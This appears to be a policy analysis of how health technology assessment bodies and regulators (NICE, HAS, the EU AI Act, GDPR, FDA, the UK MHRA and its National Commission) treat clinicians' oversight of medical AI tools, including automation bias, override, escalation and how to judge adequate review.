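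The grid covers only the machine-learning part of a longer application, so the commission may learn about the clinician's role elsewhere in the file. It is still odd that the grid omits this role, because HAS does ask manufacturers there to report the model's performance on each dataset, justify their chosen thresholds and set limits for detecting deterioration. None of these figures measure how clinicians perform when working with the model.

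### What a panel of experts considered critical

The Catalan agency AQuAS and Spain's health ministry published a user guide for assessing digital health technologies in 2023. Moltó-Puigmartí, Segur-Ferrer and colleagues, who co-wrote the guide, argue in *Adaptation of Processes for HTA of Digital Health Technologies Based on Artificial Intelligence* that assessing AI has its own requirements, which is why the agency has been adapting its process. Finland has had Digi-HTA, a framework for digital healthcare services, since 2019. Danish researchers developed MAS-AI, a research framework for medical imaging. Hill and colleagues use a 2025 watch list from Canada's Drug Agency as a source on AI for note-taking, diagnosis and remote monitoring, but it is a horizon scan, not a checklist.

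Despite these efforts, experts had not agreed on how to assess AI, according to Di Bidino, Daugbjerg and colleagues (2024) in *Health technology assessment framework for artificial intelligence-based technologies*. The researchers asked a panel of mostly European experts which topics an assessment should cover. The panel considered 65 topics, 45 from the EUnetHTA Core Model and 20 from a rapid review of the literature, in a Delphi survey, where participants see how the group voted in the first round before they vote again.

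The survey ran from April 2022 to January 2023. The researchers invited 87 experts, and 46 answered both rounds, including 12 clinicians and 7 HTA specialists but only a few patients or patient advocates. Each panellist scored each topic from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant critical to include. A topic counted as critical overall if at least 70% of the responses were in that range. 48 of the 65 topics met this threshold, including 14 of the 20 additions.

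"Human agency and oversight" was one of the 14. The supplement *Topic level responses* lists 39 ratings of critical, 6 of important but not critical, and none of unimportant. Its 86.67% share of critical ratings was well above the threshold and tied for 19th among the 65 topics. The accuracy of the AI model ranked first, with 97.78%.

It is hard to tell what the 39 experts were endorsing. Another supplement, *List of HTA topics included*, briefly describes this topic as covering a human in the loop (including a feedback loop), the technology's capability to work with people, and management by humans. An expert who wanted a doctor to approve every output and one who mainly cared about a usable screen could both have given the topic a 9. Panellists at the closing webinar said the lack of detailed definitions was a limitation. The list also has no separate topic for how much the system does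 on its own, and the two topics with "autonomy" in their names are both about patients.

The panel was less sure about the practical arrangements that oversight needs. "Health delivery process" covers work processes, staff training and the monitoring of a new technology, and 67.39% rated it critical. For "Periodic evaluation", the figure was 68.18%. Two more critical ratings would have brought the first topic up to the threshold, and one more the second, so the results are too close to show that experts like oversight in principle but don't want HTA bodies to look into how hospitals organise it. In addition, 84.78% rated as critical a separate topic on the training and information people need to use the technology. Di Bidino and colleagues say that the low agreement on organisational topics needs further investigation, because they expect AI to disrupt how services work.

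The survey produced a list of topics, so someone still has to turn "human agency and oversight" into a question and decide what a good answer looks like. The evidence needed for a good answer may not exist. Di Bidino and colleagues cite their own earlier work and a 2023 systematic review by Farah and colleagues as showing that current clinical studies of AI devices are not comprehensive enough for a full HTA.

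### The Decision Support Unit's proposals

The most detailed proposals on autonomy are in the February 2026 report that Hill and colleagues wrote for NICE's Decision Support Unit. NICE funded the report and may take account of all or part of it, but does not have to follow it. Most of its recommendations describe what NICE "could" do or "may" need. They rest on a targeted review of 37 documents: 17 guidance, policy or regulatory publications, 18 peer-reviewed studies or reviews, and 2 preprints. The review is a reasonable basis for suggesting questions, but it did not test them.

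Hill and colleagues make 12 recommendations for what they call frontier AI. They define this as AI whose effects on care, costs and risk depend on how a service configures, integrates and governs it, and which can change meaningfully after deployment. Their standard example is an AI "copilot" in the patient record system that drafts notes and looks up information.

Hill and colleagues want NICE to treat the combination of human and AI as the intervention. For example, a tool might summarise a patient's information during an urgent-care visit and suggest what to do next. Appraising only its accuracy would miss the risk that clinicians take a suggestion as authoritative because the screen shows no sign of uncertainty. NICE would therefore also assess how the tool presents its outputs and its uncertainty, what training clinicians need, how they override the tool or escalate a case, and what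 limits over-reliance. Developers would have to link each claimed benefit to the conditions that make it plausible, including the amount of human checking.

NICE could require an explicit description of autonomy for systems that can start actions or shape decisions with limited human prompting. The description would state which tasks are assistive and which are autonomous, which steps a human has to confirm, how the system conveys uncertainty, and what safeguards prevent unsafe outputs. The table gives an invented example for an urgent-care system with several functions.

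| Task | Use | Human confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the patient about symptoms | Autonomous | None during the conversation |
| Suggests possible diagnoses | Assistive | A clinician makes the diagnosis |
| Recommends blood tests | Assistive | A clinician places the order |
| Books routine appointments for lower-risk patients | Autonomous | None before the booking |
| Drafts the clinical note | Assistive | A clinician edits and signs it |

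A developer who wrote only "clinicians remain in control" would leave out the fourth row, which matters most for a seriously ill patient whom the system has rated as lower risk.

Of these instruments, the one by Hill and colleagues comes closest to requiring proof that oversight works. For systems that work across several steps of care, they want a structured analysis of possible errors, and safety testing under realistic conditions, with ambiguous cases and incomplete information. They cite a benchmarking study in which an autonomous urgent care system's recommendations broadly matched those of clinicians. Even then, they argue, an HTA body has to consider rare but serious errors, and how trust, supervision and escalation affect safety.

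NICE would tie its guidance to the version, configuration and scope it appraised, and name in advance the changes that should lead to a review. These would include a different level of autonomy, a new group of patients, a new role in the pathway, falling performance or a safety concern. This would close the gap in standard 16, because the triage system's move to unreviewed routing would call for a review even if its stated purpose stayed the same.

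But someone would have to notice the change and report it. The hospital may alter the settings without telling the manufacturer, and NICE cannot see what either is doing. Hill and colleagues suggest that the appraisal should record who is expected to notify NICE, and that contracts should assign responsibility for monitoring and version control. They also warn that reviewing too often would burden everyone involved. They do not say how large a change in autonomy must be to justify reopening an appraisal. Letting the software book appointments for 1% of patients, for example, might not be enough.

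Hill and colleagues consider supervision, escalation, training and accountability to be conditions of safe use, so a service without them in place should not introduce the technology. Under this approach, NICE would state the minimum arrangements and would not try to model what happens in a service with poor ones. Hill and colleagues leave safety regulation to the MHRA and other bodies.

This approach could help with general-purpose AI tools that clinicians already use without their employer's approval. For these tools, the practical choice is often between leaving use to each clinician's discretion and formally supervising it. Guidance could recommend a tool only for approved uses, with training, oversight and escalation routes, and local audit.

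NICE could also recommend a system for limited use while the service gathers more evidence. Staff might track override rates, failures to escalate, and differences in use between groups of patients. Stop criteria agreed in advance would trigger review, restriction or withdrawal if, for example, safety incidents rose.

### How far NICE could take the proposals

In their summary, Hill and colleagues put appraising the human and AI together in the top tier for feasibility, among changes that NICE could make in the near term. They put the structured system specification in the lowest tier, because developers do not yet provide the information consistently. But developers would use that specification to describe how humans supervise, verify or override outputs. Without it, NICE could appraise the human and AI together but would lack a standard description of what the human does. A shorter form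 with only the questions on autonomy and confirmation might be a sensible first step.

Hill and colleagues also propose a short checklist for NICE's guidance, to make reporting more consistent. Its core issues include bias, monitoring, external approvals, shared responsibilities and training, with the reporting standard CHEERS-AI for economic evidence. The system's autonomy and the point of human confirmation are not listed there, but appear under the separate recommendation on humans and AI. The list is not meant to be complete, and "information needed for safe and appropriate use" could include both. But NICE might well adopt the checklist and leave the other recommendations for later, so it would be safer for the checklist to name both.

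The bigger limitation is the focus on frontier AI. Hill and colleagues say that a locked model with a single, clearly defined output would not usually count as frontier AI. Software that grades retinal photographs or removes normal X-rays from a radiologist's list could easily fall outside their definition, even though a hospital can use either autonomously. NICE would do better to ask every AI developer about autonomy and reserve the heavier requirements on versions and updates for products that change.

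NICE has been revising the documents that would contain such questions. According to its *Accelerating innovation* (2025), NICE consolidated its healthtech programme, prepared the first part of a new evaluation manual, and in September and October 2025 consulted on changes to how it appraises devices, diagnostics and digital tools. In *NICE evaluations of AI and digital technologies*, Unwin, Njoroge and colleagues describe separate processes for products early in their evidence generation and for those further along. The early process seems a good place to ask developers to describe their product's autonomy, since they can still plan studies that match the description.

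### The instruments side by side

The table compares the two agency instruments with the expert survey and the Decision Support Unit's proposals.

| Question | NICE framework, 2022 | HAS grid, January 2022 | Di Bidino and colleagues, 2024 | Hill and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses it, and with what force? | Evaluators judge a company's evidence; no endorsement follows | Manufacturers must complete it to apply for reimbursement | Researchers; no force | Advice to NICE; not binding |
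| What does the system do on its own? | Only through the level of professional oversight | Only indirectly, through where the output goes | No separate topic | Which tasks are assistive and which autonomous |
| Does a human review outputs? | Company defines and describes the level | No item on routine review | Part of "human agency and oversight" (87% critical) | Where a human has to confirm |
| Can a human override them? | Monitoring of overrides, as an example | No item | No separate topic | How override works, and how often it happens |
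| What training do users need? | Company describes the need | No item | Separate topic (85% critical) | Training and competence, possibly as a condition |
| When do cases escalate? | Not in the oversight standard | Clinician intervention, as an example after an anomaly | No separate topic | Escalation pathways and failures |
| Does a change in autonomy lead to review? | Not unless the intended purpose also changes | No item | "Periodic evaluation" missed the threshold (68% critical) | Yes, as a named trigger |
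| Is there proof that oversight works? | A pilot site may confirm expected use | No item; results are for the model | Not covered | Evidence on human–AI interaction and realistic safety tests |

The HAS grid has the most power over manufacturers but covers the clinician's review in use the least. HAS asks for a description of the software and proof of its performance, but asks for neither about the clinician's routine review. NICE requires a clear description of oversight and says professionals should accept it, but the company still chooses the level. Only Hill and colleagues would set minimum arrangements and ask for evidence about the clinician and the software together, but their document has no official force.

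Descriptions of oversight are easy to write and compare. They are useful because an assessor can't judge an arrangement that nobody has described, and a hospital can hold a supplier to a written commitment to review every output. But a company with a well-written description and an ineffective reviewer can do as well on these checklists as a company whose reviewer catches most of the errors.

Requiring every developer to study clinicians and software together would be expensive, and excessive for a tool that only sends appointment reminders. An evaluator could now add a question to NICE's framework that would cost less to answer: did the people in the company's studies work under the oversight that the company describes in its submission? If they didn't, the studies tested a different arrangement from the one the company is offering.

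## What the law already requires and what is left to assessors

NICE lets the company choose how much professional oversight its product needs. Once its main duties start, the European Union's AI Act (2024) will go further by requiring manufacturers to design many medical AI tools so that people can oversee them, and requiring hospitals to appoint those people. But neither manufacturers nor hospitals will have to prove that these people catch the tools' errors.

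### The manufacturer's duties under Article 14

Article 14 of the Act covers "high-risk" AI systems. The provider, which for a medical device is normally the manufacturer, must match the oversight to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. It can build safeguards into the product, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation using the system, such as a hospital), or both. It must also enable the people overseeing the system to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Software that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays illustrates all five.

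Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice when something is wrong. For instance, a radiologist might need to know that the software is less accurate on bedside X-rays taken with a portable machine.

The people overseeing the system must be able to remain aware of automation bias. This is the weakest of the five requirements because it concerns awareness and not behaviour. A manufacturer could plausibly satisfy it with a warning and some training material, but a radiologist who has read the warning may still accept a wrong result.

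The people overseeing a clinical AI system must be able to interpret its output correctly. If the software displays "87", the radiologist has to know whether this means an 87% chance of a collapsed lung or a score on the manufacturer's own scale.

The people overseeing the system must be able to decide not to use it in a particular case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. If the software files its report before anyone opens the X-ray, the radiologist needs a way to withdraw the report.

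Finally, they must be able to intervene or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state. For software that removes normal X-rays from the reading list, this would presumably mean putting every X-ray back on the list.

Article 14 does not require a human in the loop for medical AI. It requires one only for certain biometric identification systems, where two people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it. A hospital could therefore let software clear normal X-rays without a person reviewing each one, as long as staff could monitor the software and step in.

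### The hospital's duties under Article 26

Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. It must also follow the manufacturer's instructions and monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend use and inform the manufacturer and the authorities.

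Article 26 of the EU AI Act does not mention time. The "support" it requires for human overseers could be read to include time, but the Act sets no minimum and leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff. A radiologist who has to confirm 100 AI readings an hour could have all the competence and authority she needs but too little time to check each reading.

The Act requires two documents that would be useful to an HTA body. Under Article 13, the manufacturer must describe the oversight measures in its instructions for use, and an assessor can compare this description with the one in the company's submission. Deployers must also keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months if they control them. The logs could help with a reassessment, though they may record only what the software did and not how long a clinician looked at the result.

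### When the duties reach medical devices

An AI medical device is high-risk under the EU AI Act if it needs certification by a third party, called a notified body. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs this certification. Manufacturers of most devices in class I, the lowest risk class, certify their own products, so those devices are not high-risk under this rule.

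According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law known as the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, including systems for triaging emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, including medical devices. A hospital could therefore have to comply for its emergency triage software eight months before it has to for its X-ray software.

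Many existing tools may remain exempt from the duties for longer. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. It sets a separate deadline for systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals. In 2030, a private clinic could still be using a retinal grader that never had to meet Article 14.

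The duties could also change before they start. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of the MDR that would move medical devices to another part of the AI Act's annex. Articles 14 and 26 would then no longer apply to them directly, although the Commission could write similar requirements into device law. The scope of "high-risk" is not settled either. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that the Commission consulted on guidelines for classifying high-risk AI, and that MedTech Europe worried about legal uncertainty for devices that combine AI with fixed rules. For now, an HTA body can base its questions on Article 14 but cannot assume that a certified device meets that article's requirements.

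### What device law and data protection law add

The MDR, which has applied since 2021, contains no separate duty of human oversight. It covers clinicians' use of a device through risk management rules, which require the manufacturer to reduce the risk of errors in use, taking into account users' training and working conditions. The manufacturer must first make the design safe where possible, then add protective measures such as alarms, and then provide warnings and, where appropriate, training.

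A manufacturer that relies on a radiologist to catch the software's mistakes is using the radiologist as a risk control and has to account for this in its risk file. If the intended purpose includes no reviewer, the MDR does not require the manufacturer to add one, as long as the benefits outweigh the remaining risks. So the notified body may look closely at human review for one product and not at all for another that analyzes the same X-rays.

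Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people, including patients, the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. Decisions that use health data also need either explicit consent or a substantial public interest with a basis in law. Where the exception for contracts or consent applies, the patient can still obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

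European data protection authorities have said in guidelines that token human involvement does not take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, so a clinician's signature on an unread recommendation would probably not be enough. The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The guidelines also include decisions that affect access to health services among those that may be significant enough for Article 22 to apply. A patient whom triage software sends to a pharmacy without any review might therefore have a claim, depending on what the patient lost by it.

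In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The case was about loans, but a clinic that follows a risk score almost every time could face a similar argument. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the UK's version of Article 22 of the GDPR. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it.

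Article 22 is of limited use to an assessor because it protects patients mainly by letting them object. A patient wrongly told that their retina is healthy has no reason to ask for a human review. The right also does not depend on the reviewer's accuracy, so a reviewer who considers every case properly but misses most of the errors would probably still count as human involvement.

### The United States: review as a way out of device law

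US law uses the clinician's review to decide whether some software is a device at all. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software falls outside the device rules if it meets four conditions, which FDA explains in its *Clinical Decision Support Software* guidance, revised in January 2026:

- The software does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns from equipment such as a heart monitor.
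- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decisions on prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations about them.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

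Software is exempt only if it meets all four conditions. Software that reads chest X-rays or retinal photographs is a device even if a specialist checks every result, because it analyses images. An app that advises patients directly doesn't qualify for exemption either, because no professional receives the recommendation. Software that compares a patient's record with a published guideline and shows the relevant passage probably qualifies.

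FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by explaining the software's purpose and the patient data it needs, and by describing in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it is based on and how well it performed in validation. Software for time-critical decisions does not qualify, since the clinician is unlikely to have time to examine the basis for a recommendation. In the 2026 revision, FDA said it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions. This is sensible when a guideline gives one clear answer, but the clinician has no alternative on the screen to compare it with.

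Under the exemption, the clinician's opportunity to check the software replaces FDA review. Software qualifies based on what the developer intends and provides, and FDA does not measure how often clinicians check it. Because an insurer has no FDA review of exempt software to rely on, it has more reason to ask how clinicians use that software than how they use an authorised device.

The UK has a similar boundary for software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, recent MHRA guidance confirms that some of these products are not regulated as medical devices if intended solely for tasks such as transcribing, summarising or suggesting codes for a clinician to review. No device regulator has examined these products, so the main safeguard is the clinician's review, which fails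 if the clinician signs drafts without reading them.

### The UK's National Commission

The MHRA set up an independent expert body to advise on new rules. In June 2026 it published the results of its call for evidence, which drew 761 responses. According to Patient Safety Learning, a UK charity, one finding was a strong consensus that AI should support professionals and should not be fully responsible for clinical decisions. Patients and the public expected a human clinician to check decisions involving AI. Industry respondents supported human-in-the-loop safeguards, while healthcare professionals and their organisations warned of over-reliance on AI outputs.

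These views came from people who chose to respond, so they show what this group wants but are not evidence of what works. The professionals' warning about over-reliance also weakens the case for depending on the clinician's check that the public expects, because a clinician who trusts the AI too much will not check it properly.

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* on 10 September. Its remit covered clinical practice, accountability and the governance of healthcare organisations as well as devices, and its recommendations mostly concern the conditions in which clinicians oversee AI. HTN reports that the Commission wants manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators to have distinct responsibilities. Contracts between manufacturers and providers would state who supplies each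 risk control, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities".

This contract proposal is recommendation 28 of 44, according to a 2026 article by Susannah Jury and Issy Peacock on the legal site Mondaq. Recommendation 33 is for providers to train their staff to use AI in their practice. Jury and Peacock add that guidance issued at the same time by NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, also stresses appropriate human oversight and clear roles.

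The Commission also recognised that clinicians could become a "liability sink", taking the blame when an AI tool goes wrong. Sarah Townley of Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, welcomed this in Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* and agreed that professionals should not be accountable for risks they cannot realistically manage. Her organisation has an interest in this view, but it gives assessors a useful test. If a radiologist could not realistically spot a certain kind of error, her signature does not guard against it, whoever is liable.

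The Commission proposes authorising some products in stages. According to HTN, a product could first go to providers that can show they are ready for AI, with additional risk controls, while they gather evidence for full authorisation. This stage would be a good time to study the clinicians as well as the software.

The government replied within a month. MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 6 October, accepts all 44 recommendations and sets out initial steps for each. According to Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026), the response does not immediately change the law. A detailed implementation plan is due by spring 2027.

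The law firm describes two MHRA plans that could matter a lot for oversight. The MHRA intends to consult by spring 2027 on a new approach to intended purpose that takes account of a product's functions, design and context of use. This might finally cover Hill and colleagues' triage system, whose stated purpose could stay the same even if the clinician was removed. The MHRA also plans guidance on usability and human factors, meaning how people work with a device in practice. It could use this guidance to ask manufacturers for tests with clinicians, but it has not yet committed to doing so.

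A planned working group will clarify who is responsible for what. Burges Salmon lists the group's members as the health department, the MHRA, the care regulator, NHS Resolution, the professional regulators and "other bodies". NICE is not named, but it should be in the group if its guidance will make particular oversight arrangements a condition of use.

### What an assessor can take as settled

An HTA body lacks both the staff and the powers to repeat a regulator's work, and mostly doesn't need to. The table shows one possible way to divide the work between them for a device that a notified body has certified, assuming the AI Act's duties already apply.

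| Matter | What the assessor can take from authorisation | What the assessor still has to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The intended purpose, users and patients | Does the health service plan to use it in the same way? |
| Performance | Evidence that the device performs as the manufacturer claims | Do patients do better than with the comparator? |
| Override and stop controls | The controls exist, and the instructions explain them | Do staff use them on the right cases, and in time? |
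| Automation bias | The manufacturer has made overseers aware of it | How often do clinicians accept a wrong output? |
| The reviewer | The hospital has a legal duty to appoint someone competent | Who is it, how many cases do they review an hour, and who covers nights? |
| Changes | The manufacturer has duties when it changes the device | Who reports it if the hospital changes the settings? |

The last column is needed because the AI Act's duties cover what people are able to do. Suppose two hospitals use the same certified X-ray software, with trained staff and a working override button, and both comply fully with Article 26. Over a year, the software misses 20 collapsed lungs at each. Radiologists find 16 of these cases at one hospital and 4 at the other, where they are busier. Only a study of clinicians working with the software could reveal this difference.

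How much an assessor can take as settled also depends on how the product reached the market. HTN reports the Commission's finding that manufacturers self-declare many AI products as class I, which leaves the risks and benefits poorly understood. For these products, most of the middle column rests only on the manufacturer's own claims. For a note-taking tool or decision-support software outside device law, there may not even be such claims. An HTA body should therefore establish the product's regulatory route before deciding what to leave out of its own assessment.

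### The objection that this duplicates regulation

Manufacturers can object that they already explain their users, risks and safeguards to a regulator, and that further questions from an HTA body add delay without making anyone safer. The Commission's call for evidence gives them some support. The trade association techUK quotes its finding that stakeholders want an approach that "addresses existing duplication and fragmented oversight", and reports in *Safe, Fast and Trusted* that two-thirds of industry respondents thought the current framework restricts innovation. An HTA body might also contradict the regulator by demanding review of every case for a device authorised to work without it.

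The objection is right about paperwork. A company that has described its override function in its instructions for use should not have to reword that description for NICE, HAS and each hospital. techUK's call for "reusability of assurance" is reasonable. An HTA body could accept the regulatory documents for everything in the middle column of the table, and it has no good reason to inspect the stop button itself.

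It is much less convincing about the questions in the last column, because a regulator does not normally answer them. A notified body certifies a device for a whole market and cannot know how many radiologists work nights in a particular hospital. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare wrote in its *Call for Evidence Summary of Findings* (2026) that governance, oversight or training might address some of the issues better than national regulation. If so, someone other than the device regulator has to examine those issues before the health service pays.

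A regulator can reasonably conclude that software is safe enough to sell for use without review, and an HTA body can find, without contradicting the regulator, that the savings in its own health system don't justify the extra missed cases. This finding does not overrule the regulator, because the manufacturer can still sell the product. But the HTA body should explain its decision in terms of local patients, staffing and costs. If its only reason is general unease about autonomous use, the manufacturer's complaint is fair.

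Regulators could take over some of the assessors' work. If the MHRA's human-factors guidance led manufacturers to test how often typical clinicians notice the software's errors, assessors could use the results and drop that question for hospitals with similar working conditions. They would still need to ask it about a hospital where radiologists read twice as many X-rays an hour as those in the test.

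## How much clinical oversight counts as adequate

An assessor may learn that a hospital's radiologists read twice as many X-rays an hour as those in the manufacturer's tests without knowing whether that is too many. NICE's rule for such questions, at the end of standard 6 in its Evidence Standards Framework, is that professional oversight should be proportionate to the risk if the product fails to perform as expected, and that higher levels "may be needed" when the consequences would be serious or critical.

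### Where NICE's rule applies

NICE places standard 6 among nine "design factors", so a company should settle the level of oversight while it is still designing the product. The standard applies to every tier, and NICE's user guide lists it among those especially relevant to data-driven products. It is also in the reduced set of 16 standards for promising products that enter an evidence-generation programme. That set omits the standards on effectiveness and real-world results, so a company may have to match its oversight to the risk of failure before anyone knows how often the product fails.

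NHS buyers do not have to use the framework, and NICE does not use it to produce its own guidance. The framework excludes embedded software, so the rule covers an app that suggests a dose to a doctor but not an algorithm inside an insulin pump that sets the dose by itself.

NICE does not name any study that would show the chosen level of oversight is adequate. The company can support its description of that oversight with material it prepares for other standards. Under standard 2, it reports how the intended users took part in designing or testing the product and whether they found it acceptable. Under standard 8, it shows that UK professionals helped to develop the product or support its use. This material may persuade an evaluator that professionals accept the product, but not that they catch its errors.

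The rule is also vague about what counts as a "higher" level. NICE does not rank its examples, such as case-by-case review and periodic review of trends. A radiologist who glances at every scan covers more patients than one who carefully re-reads one scan in twenty, but may find fewer errors.

The words "serious" and "critical" match the conditions in the IMDRF grid, which NICE maps onto UK device classes. Software that drives the management of a critical condition, for example, would probably be in class 2b, the second-highest class. Using the class to set the level of oversight risks circular reasoning because, as NICE notes, the class may itself depend on the level of professional oversight. A company could promise close review, get a lower class because of it, and then argue that the low class justifies little review. An assessor can avoid this by first estimating the harm as if nobody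 reviewed the outputs, and then deciding how much review to require.

### The argument for proportionality

NICE does not spell out its reasoning, but the rule seems to rest on an argument like this:

1. An AI tool's failures differ in how much harm they do.
2. Review by a clinician prevents some of that harm.
3. Review takes clinical time, which is scarce.
4. So clinicians should review most where the risk is highest.

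The severity of a failure depends on the service using the tool as well as on the tool itself. Software that misses a small fracture does little harm in a hospital where a specialist sees the patient the next day, but more in a remote clinic that sends the patient home for six weeks. So an assessor has to estimate severity for a particular service.

The claim that review prevents harm is the weakest premise, partly because of automation bias. Suppose software produces 10,000 outputs a year, 100 of them wrong, and a clinician spends one minute reviewing each output, or about 167 hours in all. That is just under three hours per corrected error if she corrects 60 of them, and 33 hours if she corrects only five. If she corrects 60 but also mistakenly changes 50 of the 9,900 correct outputs, the total number of errors falls by only 10.

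In symbols, reviewing a case is worthwhile when

*p* × *d* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *k* + *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, *d* is the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong output in time, and *h* is the harm this prevents. The terms that count against review are *f*, the chance that she spoils a correct output; *k*, the harm this does; and *c*, the value of whatever else she could have done with the time. Risk in the usual sense is *p* × *h*. If *d* is close to zero, review is a waste of time however high the risk.

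Clinical time is scarce, but review doesn't always take much more of it. A doctor who prescribes a drug has to look at the patient's record anyway, so checking a suggested dose may add only a few seconds. But re-reading a scan that software has marked as normal takes about as long as reading it without the software. Review can also delay decisions for patients in medical emergencies, as Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) accept in *AI and Human Oversight*, although they still want oversight in proportion to risk.

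Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion depends on a fourth, that review works about as well for dangerous failures as for minor ones, which isn't always true. If software adjusts a ventilator every few seconds, no clinician can approve each change, however dangerous a wrong setting would be. The hospital would need another protection, such as hard limits on the settings, or would have to do without the tool. Higher risk justifies more protection, and a clinician's review is only one way to provide it.

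### Six things an assessor can check

"Adequate" is too broad a word to check directly. The table divides it into six parts, with an invented failure for each.

| Part | What the assessor can check | An arrangement that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Could the reviewer do the task without the software? | A new doctor confirms doses of a drug she has never prescribed |
| Information | Does she see what the software based its output on? | The screen shows only "low risk" |
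| Time | How many cases does she review in the busiest hour? | She has 15 seconds for each CT scan |
| Authority | Can she reject an output on her own judgement? | Each rejection needs a manager's approval |
| Timing | Does she finish before harm can occur? | A pharmacist checks the dose the morning after the patient received it |
| Escalation | Whom does she call if she is unsure, and is that person on duty? | The only specialist leaves at six |

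Reviewers' competence can decline after an assessment because people lose skills they don't use. The World Medical Association (WMA, 2025), a federation of national doctors' associations, wants hospitals to prevent this with refresher training, simulations and written procedures for when the AI is unavailable. An assessor could ask when the reviewers last did the task unaided. A radiologist who hasn't read a chest X-ray without software for three years may still have the qualification but be less able to catch the software's errors than she was.

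The information on the screen may be wrong. *Cautious optimism* (Townsend, Hodge and colleagues, 2025), a study of public attitudes, describes DAISY, a prototype that triages patients in an emergency department. Patients enter their symptoms on a tablet, connected devices measure vital signs such as blood pressure, and the system suggests possible conditions and further tests for a practitioner to approve, amend or reject. Townsend and colleagues also point out that a robotic triage system could fail to recognise that a patient is hard of hearing or speaks with an accent. A practitioner who sees only a summary could then approve a conclusion that is reasonable but based on a wrong answer. Speaking to the patient as well might reveal the mistake.

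Review time is easy to measure, but neither standard 6 nor the WMA's statement sets a minimum per case. A hospital could estimate the time per case by dividing reviewers' working hours by the number of cases, or take it from the software's logs. The WMA would restrict the use of logs. It wants hospitals to use data that identify individual clinicians only for purposes those clinicians know about and have agreed to, and never to penalise them or set unrealistic quotas. An assessor can respect this by asking for the spread of review times across a department. The share of reviews that lasted under five seconds is more useful than the average, because a few long reviews can hide many very short ones.

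On authority, Kandikatla and Radeljić argue that reviewers need the independence to question and challenge outputs. The WMA suggests tracking the AI's recommendations alongside the final clinical decisions, and wants doctors to be able to report incidents. If a reviewer has rejected no outputs in a year, an assessor would have to talk to her to find out whether the software is excellent or she has learned that rejecting an output causes trouble.

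An assessor shouldn't average the six parts into a score, because strength in some parts can't make up for failure in another. For example, a skilled reviewer with full information and authority can't prevent an error if she reviews the case after the patient has received the drug. It is better to set a minimum for each part and raise it with the risk, so that a dangerous drug requires a more experienced reviewer and more time than a routine referral. The same parts apply when staff check only a sample of cases, but those staff need the authority to stop the tool as well as to correct a single output.

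### Three tools under the same rule

The rule's effect depends on the tool. The table applies it to three invented products: an app that explains how to manage lymphoedema (swelling from a build-up of fluid), software that sorts a radiology worklist, and software that recommends doses of gentamicin, an antibiotic that can permanently damage hearing.

| Tool | NICE's category | A bad failure | Can staff undo the harm? | Plausible oversight |
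|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lymphoedema app | Tier B | It omits the advice to get infected skin treated quickly | Usually, if the reader sees a doctor soon | Experts check the content at set intervals |
| Radiology worklist | Tier C, "drive" or "diagnose" | It moves an urgent scan to the bottom | Not if the patient gets much worse while waiting | A maximum wait, staff who can move scans up, and a weekly audit |
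| Gentamicin doses | Tier C, "drive" | It recommends far too much | Often not | The prescriber checks each dose before a nurse gives it |

Under standard 7, the company should have relevant experts review and update the app's health information at defined intervals, such as every year. Nobody would expect a clinician to read each page before a user does. Periodic review suits a fixed set of articles. If the app instead uses AI to write a new answer to each question, the experts can't check the text in advance and would have to read a sample of real answers. If it starts to tailor its guidance to the user's own data, it probably moves into tier C.

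The worklist software is harder to place. NICE's *Classification of digital health technologies* counts triage that uses individual patients' health data as driving clinical management. Yet NICE's user guide lists AI that fast-tracks the diagnosis of suspected lung cancer as an example of a product that diagnoses. For a critical condition, NICE's mapping would put the software in class 2b under "drive" and class 3 under "diagnose", so two assessors could disagree about its risk before looking at any evidence.

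Checking the software's ranking of scans case by case would defeat its purpose, because a radiologist has to read a scan to know how urgent it is. But radiologists eventually read every scan, so the department learns which urgent ones the software ranked too low. Few tools have errors that are this easy to count. The weekly audit can use these results, and the maximum wait limits the harm from ranking errors in the meantime.

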